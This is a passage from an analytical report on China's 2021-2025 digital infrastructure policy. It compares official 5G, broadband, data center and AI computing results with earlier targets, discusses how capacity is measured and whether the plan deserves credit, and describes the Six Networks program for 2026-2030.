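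The evidence best fits two policies that ran in parallel under the NDRC. East Data West Computing had its own founding documents and approval procedure, though the new infrastructure plan probably also included parts of it. The NDRC was already preparing that plan in April 2021, a month before the hub plan, so it was working on both at the same time. It is unlikely to have left its largest data center project out of a plan that very probably covers data centers. But even if the unpublished text discusses the hubs, that would show only that the State Council endorsed a project already under way.

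## What had been built by 2025, and can the plan take credit?

China ended the five-year period with more 5G stations, more fast broadband and probably far more computing capacity than MIIT had forecast in 2021. The State Council's own targets, if it set any, are unknown, so these results can't show directly whether the unpublished plan succeeded.

### Results against the published targets

Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said China had 4.55 million 5G base stations and 226 million gigabit broadband users at the end of June 2025, according to CGTN's *China's digital infrastructure makes great strides during 14th Five-Year Plan period*. That is about 32 base stations per 10,000 people, already well above MIIT's target of 26.

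Full-year results are in MIIT's *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), the ministry's communications plan for 2026-2030. In the table below, the 2025 targets for networks and PUE come from MIIT's 2021 plan, and those for AI computing and storage come from an October 2023 action plan from MIIT and five other departments.

| Indicator | Target for 2025 | Official 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 5G base stations per 10,000 people | 26 | 34 |
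| 5G user rate | 56% | 85.7% |
| Gigabit broadband subscribers | 60 million | 240 million |
| PUE of new large and very large data centers | below 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Intelligent computing capacity | 105 EFLOPS | 1,590 EFLOPS (not comparable) |
| Advanced data storage | 540 exabytes | 540 exabytes |

The broadband result is easy to check. 朱 and 孙 (2026), in *2025年我国通信业实现平稳增长 电信业务收入同比增长0.7%*, report 691 million fixed broadband users at the end of 2025, 34.5% of them at gigabit speeds, which gives 238 million gigabit users. They also report that 5G users made up 65.9% of mobile phone users, well below MIIT's 85.7%, probably because MIIT divided the 1.2 billion 5G users by the whole population. The lower figure is a share of phone subscriptions, and many people have more than one. China passed the 56% target by either measure.

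The PUE figure excludes older and smaller data centers. It also doesn't show whether the hubs met their stricter target of an average below 1.25 for new sites.

The reported 540 exabytes of "advanced" storage (mostly solid-state drives) matches the action plan's target suspiciously well. The plan called for 1,800 exabytes of total storage by 2025, 30% of it advanced, which is exactly 540. China may have hit the target exactly, or MIIT may have estimated the result from the target.

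MIIT's new table leaves out other results. The departments' action plan set targets for total computing capacity of 220 EFLOPS in 2023, 260 in 2024 and 300 in 2025, and called for 50 intelligent computing centers by 2025. The table has no total for all kinds of computing and no count of centers or racks. It also doesn't show whether western data centers reached the 50% utilization that the NDRC had wanted by 2025.

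MIIT puts investment in information infrastructure at 3.7 trillion yuan for 2021-2025, counting telecom operators and larger internet companies. This may not be comparable with the 1.2 trillion yuan the ministry gave in 2021, which is about a third as large. MIIT's new table lists both five-year totals and the change from one total to the next, and the 1.2 trillion yuan may have been such a change rather than a total.

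### How much computing capacity does China have?

The NDRC put intelligent computing capacity at 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026, 2.5 times the level of a year earlier, as China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026) reports. By the end of June it was 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177%, according to Xinhua. These figures imply the totals for 2025:

March 2025: 1,882 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 753 EFLOPS

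June 2025: 2,185 ÷ 2.77 ≈ 789 EFLOPS

The second divisor is 2.77 because a rise of 177% comes on top of the original 100%. Together with MIIT's year-end figure, the numbers form a series:

| Date | Intelligent computing (EFLOPS) | Growth since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 753 | |
| June 2025 | about 789 | 5% |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 102% |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 18% |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16% |

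On these figures, companies added as much AI capacity in the second half of 2025 as China had built in all the years before. That is possible in a boom, but some of the jump may come from better counting. Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) reports that MIIT has begun to monitor computing facilities automatically, which could count equipment that officials had missed.

The series is also hard to compare with the 2025 targets. Xinhua's *算力网如何迈向价值释放新阶段？* (2026) labels the March 2026 figure "FP16", meaning officials counted calculations on 16-bit numbers. MIIT doesn't state the numerical precision of its year-end figure, but the figure fits the same series. The departments didn't state a precision in the 2023 action plan either.

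The choice matters a great deal. Nvidia rates its A100, an AI chip from 2020, at 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 19.5 trillion with ordinary 32-bit numbers, a ratio of 16 to 1. The chip also has a simplified 32-bit mode that reaches 156 trillion, which makes the ratio only 2 to 1. If all of China's AI chips behaved like the A100, the 1,590 EFLOPS would shrink as follows:

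1,590 ÷ 16 ≈ 99 EFLOPS

1,590 ÷ 2 = 795 EFLOPS

China narrowly missed its target of 105 EFLOPS if the departments meant ordinary 32-bit numbers, but beat it more than seven times over if they meant the simplified mode. Neither result is a proper conversion, because China's installed chips have different ratios. A single project shows how much the units have changed. Xinhua reports that the first phase of one computing center in Qingyang, still under construction in July 2026, is to supply 108 EFLOPS from about 8,800 racks. Taken at face value, that is more AI capacity than the departments had wanted for the whole country by 2025.

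Another problem is that the departments defined total capacity in the action plan as the sum of general, intelligent and supercomputing capacity. Engineers usually rate supercomputers at 64 bits and AI chips at 16 or fewer, so a simple sum gives AI chips far too much weight. The machines are also poor substitutes for each other. A bank can't easily run its accounts on AI chips, and training a large model on ordinary processors would take a very long time. Liu's claim, reported by CGTN, that China's total computing power ranks second in the world depends on the same choices about how to count capacity.

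Electricity use would be a more neutral measure, because a kilowatt-hour is the same for every chip. Xinhua reports that computing centers used nearly as much electricity in 2025 as two Three Gorges power stations generate in a year, or very roughly 200 billion kilowatt-hours. But State Grid's research institute estimated that data centers already used more than that in 2020. Consumption almost certainly rose during the building boom, so the two estimates probably cover different sets of facilities.

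### What else drove construction?

Companies paid for most of what was built. The 3.7 trillion yuan figure covers only company investment, because MIIT compiled it from telecom operators and internet firms. However, the three big operators are state-owned, and a company can respond to a government plan while spending its own money. The plan could therefore still have affected investment, but only through company decisions.

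Demand explains the growth in AI computing better than the plan does. Daily use of AI models in China passed 140 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in March 2026, more than 1,000 times the level two years earlier, according to Xinhua. In 2021, MIIT expected total computing capacity to grow by 27% a year. If planners had foreseen the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they would presumably have chosen a much higher number. The timing also points to demand, because about half of the AI capacity in place at the end of 2025 first appears in the figures for the last six months of the five-year period.

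From October 2022, US export controls restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which made some of the best equipment scarce or unavailable. *我国新一代信息技术产业发展回顾与展望* (邬, 余, 周 and colleagues, 2026) still lists core components and advanced chipmaking among the industry's weak points. The controls also gave Chinese buyers and officials a reason to support domestic suppliers. The national supercomputing network's main node, in Zhengzhou, now runs 60,000 Chinese AI chips, according to *十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (刘, 2026). China might have built more without the controls, so comparing capacity before and after 2021 could understate what its own policies achieved.

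Later policies are another rival explanation. The NDRC's green data center plan of December 2021 set explicit PUE limits, so it is a more obvious cause of better efficiency than a plan whose rules are not public. East Data West Computing steered large projects toward the hubs. The 2023 action plan directed officials to focus on AI computing in the western hubs and in places with an established AI industry.

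The case for crediting the plan is strongest for 5G and fiber. Ministers asked for both at the September 2021 meeting, and state-owned operators build most of the networks. But China already had most of the world's 5G stations by that autumn, and MIIT's own plan sets numerical targets for both. The State Council's plan may have helped keep construction going, but the results would look much the same if it had added nothing to MIIT's plan.

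### What evidence would settle the question?

The plan's text would help most in judging whether it deserves credit. If it names projects, duties or sums of money that do not appear in earlier documents, researchers could check whether officials acted on them. The next best source is paperwork that cites the plan, such as an application for special-purpose bonds, a land approval or an operator's investment budget, because it would link the plan to specific projects.

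Statistical comparison is harder, because the plan applied to the whole country at once and left no unaffected region to compare against. Comparing data center construction inside and outside the hubs would measure the effect of East Data West Computing instead. Timing offers a slightly better test, because the AI boom could not have caused an increase during the 14 months between the plan's approval in September 2021 and ChatGPT's release. A clear rise in new project approvals during that period, in fields that no other policy covered, would be evidence that the plan had an effect. Project starts would be less useful, since companies had often prepared them for a year or more.

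None of this evidence is public. Based on what is known, the plan deserves little credit for the surge in AI capacity, and it is unclear how much it deserves for the networks.

### Empty racks and isolated data centers

A large national total can include a lot of unused equipment, so in the 2023 action plan officials called for closer review of new projects in areas where less than half the racks were in use. But a rack counted as in use can hold idle servers, so the share of racks in use doesn't show how busy the chips are.

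According to Xinhua, regions built facilities for themselves, with scattered resources and different standards, which left China with many "islands of computing power" (算力孤岛). Li Zhaoli, a general manager in the cloud business of Inspur, which sells computing, gave Xinhua a longer list of faults that included inconsistent standards, weak demand from applications, immature business models and resources that are hard to schedule.

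Part of the problem is that AI chips from different makers need different software, so a program written for one brand may need substantial changes before it runs on another. A developer can therefore use spare chips in another city only if the software is compatible and the network is fast enough to move the data.

The government's response is to connect isolated computing centers. By July 2026, the national monitoring and scheduling platform covered about 1,370 EFLOPS, or 72% of the intelligent computing capacity recorded in March. Xinhua reports that a separate national service platform is a marketplace where over 200 providers list more than 2,000 computing products for about 10,000 business users. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) cites MIIT data showing that more than 70 transmission channels linked the hubs with key regions by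 the end of June.

Connection to a platform doesn't mean that work moves. Liu Wu, who runs a data center company in the Tianfu cluster near Chengdu, told Xinhua that a western scheduling platform matches idle capacity in many places with urgent jobs. The company's own platform offers about 10 EFLOPS, roughly half a percent of the national total.

Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president of the Henan arm of the computer maker Sugon, makes the boldest claim, crediting scheduling across centers with raising utilization in the supercomputing network from under 50% to full load. Sugon has an interest in making that claim. Demand for AI computing was also rising fast at the time, so many of the machines might have filled up without any scheduling.

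These accounts all come from officials, state media or companies that sell computing. Because these sources had little reason to invent the problem, their accounts are good evidence that it was real, but they don't reliably show how large it was or whether it has ended. An independent audit would have to measure how many hours the chips are in use, separately for old and new sites, in both the west and the east.

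The other official answer to overbuilding is to let the market decide. At a press conference in June 2026, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao gave market forces the "decisive role" in the computing power network, according to China Daily. Companies that spend their own money have a good reason not to build empty data centers. But Hou Yu of China International Engineering Consulting Corporation told Xinhua that private firms can also draw on subsidies for green electricity and fixed investment, and that governments issue vouchers for computing. Such support can make a project profitable for its owner even if demand is weak. In November 2026 the NDRC's infrastructure director, Xia Xin, promised to build "moderately ahead" of demand but not excessively so (祝, 2026, *“十五五”基础设施体系怎么建，国家发改委最新定调*), without giving a number for what would be excessive.

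### From new infrastructure to the Six Networks

In April 2026 the Politburo called for stronger planning and construction of "Six Networks" (六张网): water, power grids, computing, communications, underground city pipes and logistics. This gave the computing power network the same rank as water and electricity. It also put digital and traditional infrastructure back into one program, whereas the NDRC's 2020 definition had treated new infrastructure as a separate category.

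The design of the computing network is mostly inherited. Officials call its layout "8+10+3": eight hubs and ten clusters from East Data West Computing, plus three new zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply. The aim in these zones is to plan data centers and power plants together, with direct lines from wind and solar farms where possible, and to shift flexible computing work to times when power is plentiful.

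NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi expected computing networks to receive 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in 2026-2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The figure is a forecast rather than a budget, and 刘's account of the same press conference attributes it to estimates by unnamed "relevant institutions". Hou gave a market estimate of just over 400 billion yuan for 2026. If that is right and covers the same things, investment would have to average about 900 billion yuan a year in the other four years to reach 4 trillion.

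MIIT expects investment in all information infrastructure, including networks, to total 3.8 trillion yuan over the same five years. The forecast for computing alone is larger, so the two figures must cover different companies or different kinds of spending.

MIIT's target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030 requires capacity to grow about 44% a year from its 2025 level, much more slowly than it has grown recently. The ministry also wants clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 AI chips, wider use of Chinese chips, and a system of facilities at hub, regional and local levels.

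In October 2026 the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission issued a new informatization plan, summarized in Yicai's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026). The commission called for building the national computing network faster and distributing general computing, intelligent computing and supercomputing better. It also called for digital upgrades to transport, energy, municipal works and water systems, much as ministers had in September 2021.

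### Is there a new infrastructure plan for 2026-2030?

No such plan is publicly known as of early December 2026. Separate plans appear to have replaced it. 刘 reports that the NDRC is working with other departments on a special plan or implementation scheme for each of the six networks. Xinhua's *强基赋能 夯实高质量发展底座* (2026) reviews the national plans behind the program. It cites plans for power systems, communications, urban renewal and transport hubs, among others, but none for new infrastructure as a whole. For the computing network, it relies on MIIT's communications plan.

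The term "new infrastructure" is still in use. In November, Xia spoke of building new infrastructure moderately ahead of demand, as one part of the work on information systems. In the draft of the general plan for 2026-2030, *15th Five Year Plan Draft NON FINAL* (2026), the relevant chapter is about a "modern infrastructure system", a broader heading that can include pipes and railways as well as data centers.

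An unpublished successor is unlikely. The State Council never published the previous plan either, but it announced that plan in September of the first year of the period. The same point in the new period has passed without a similar announcement, and the NDRC has described a different arrangement.
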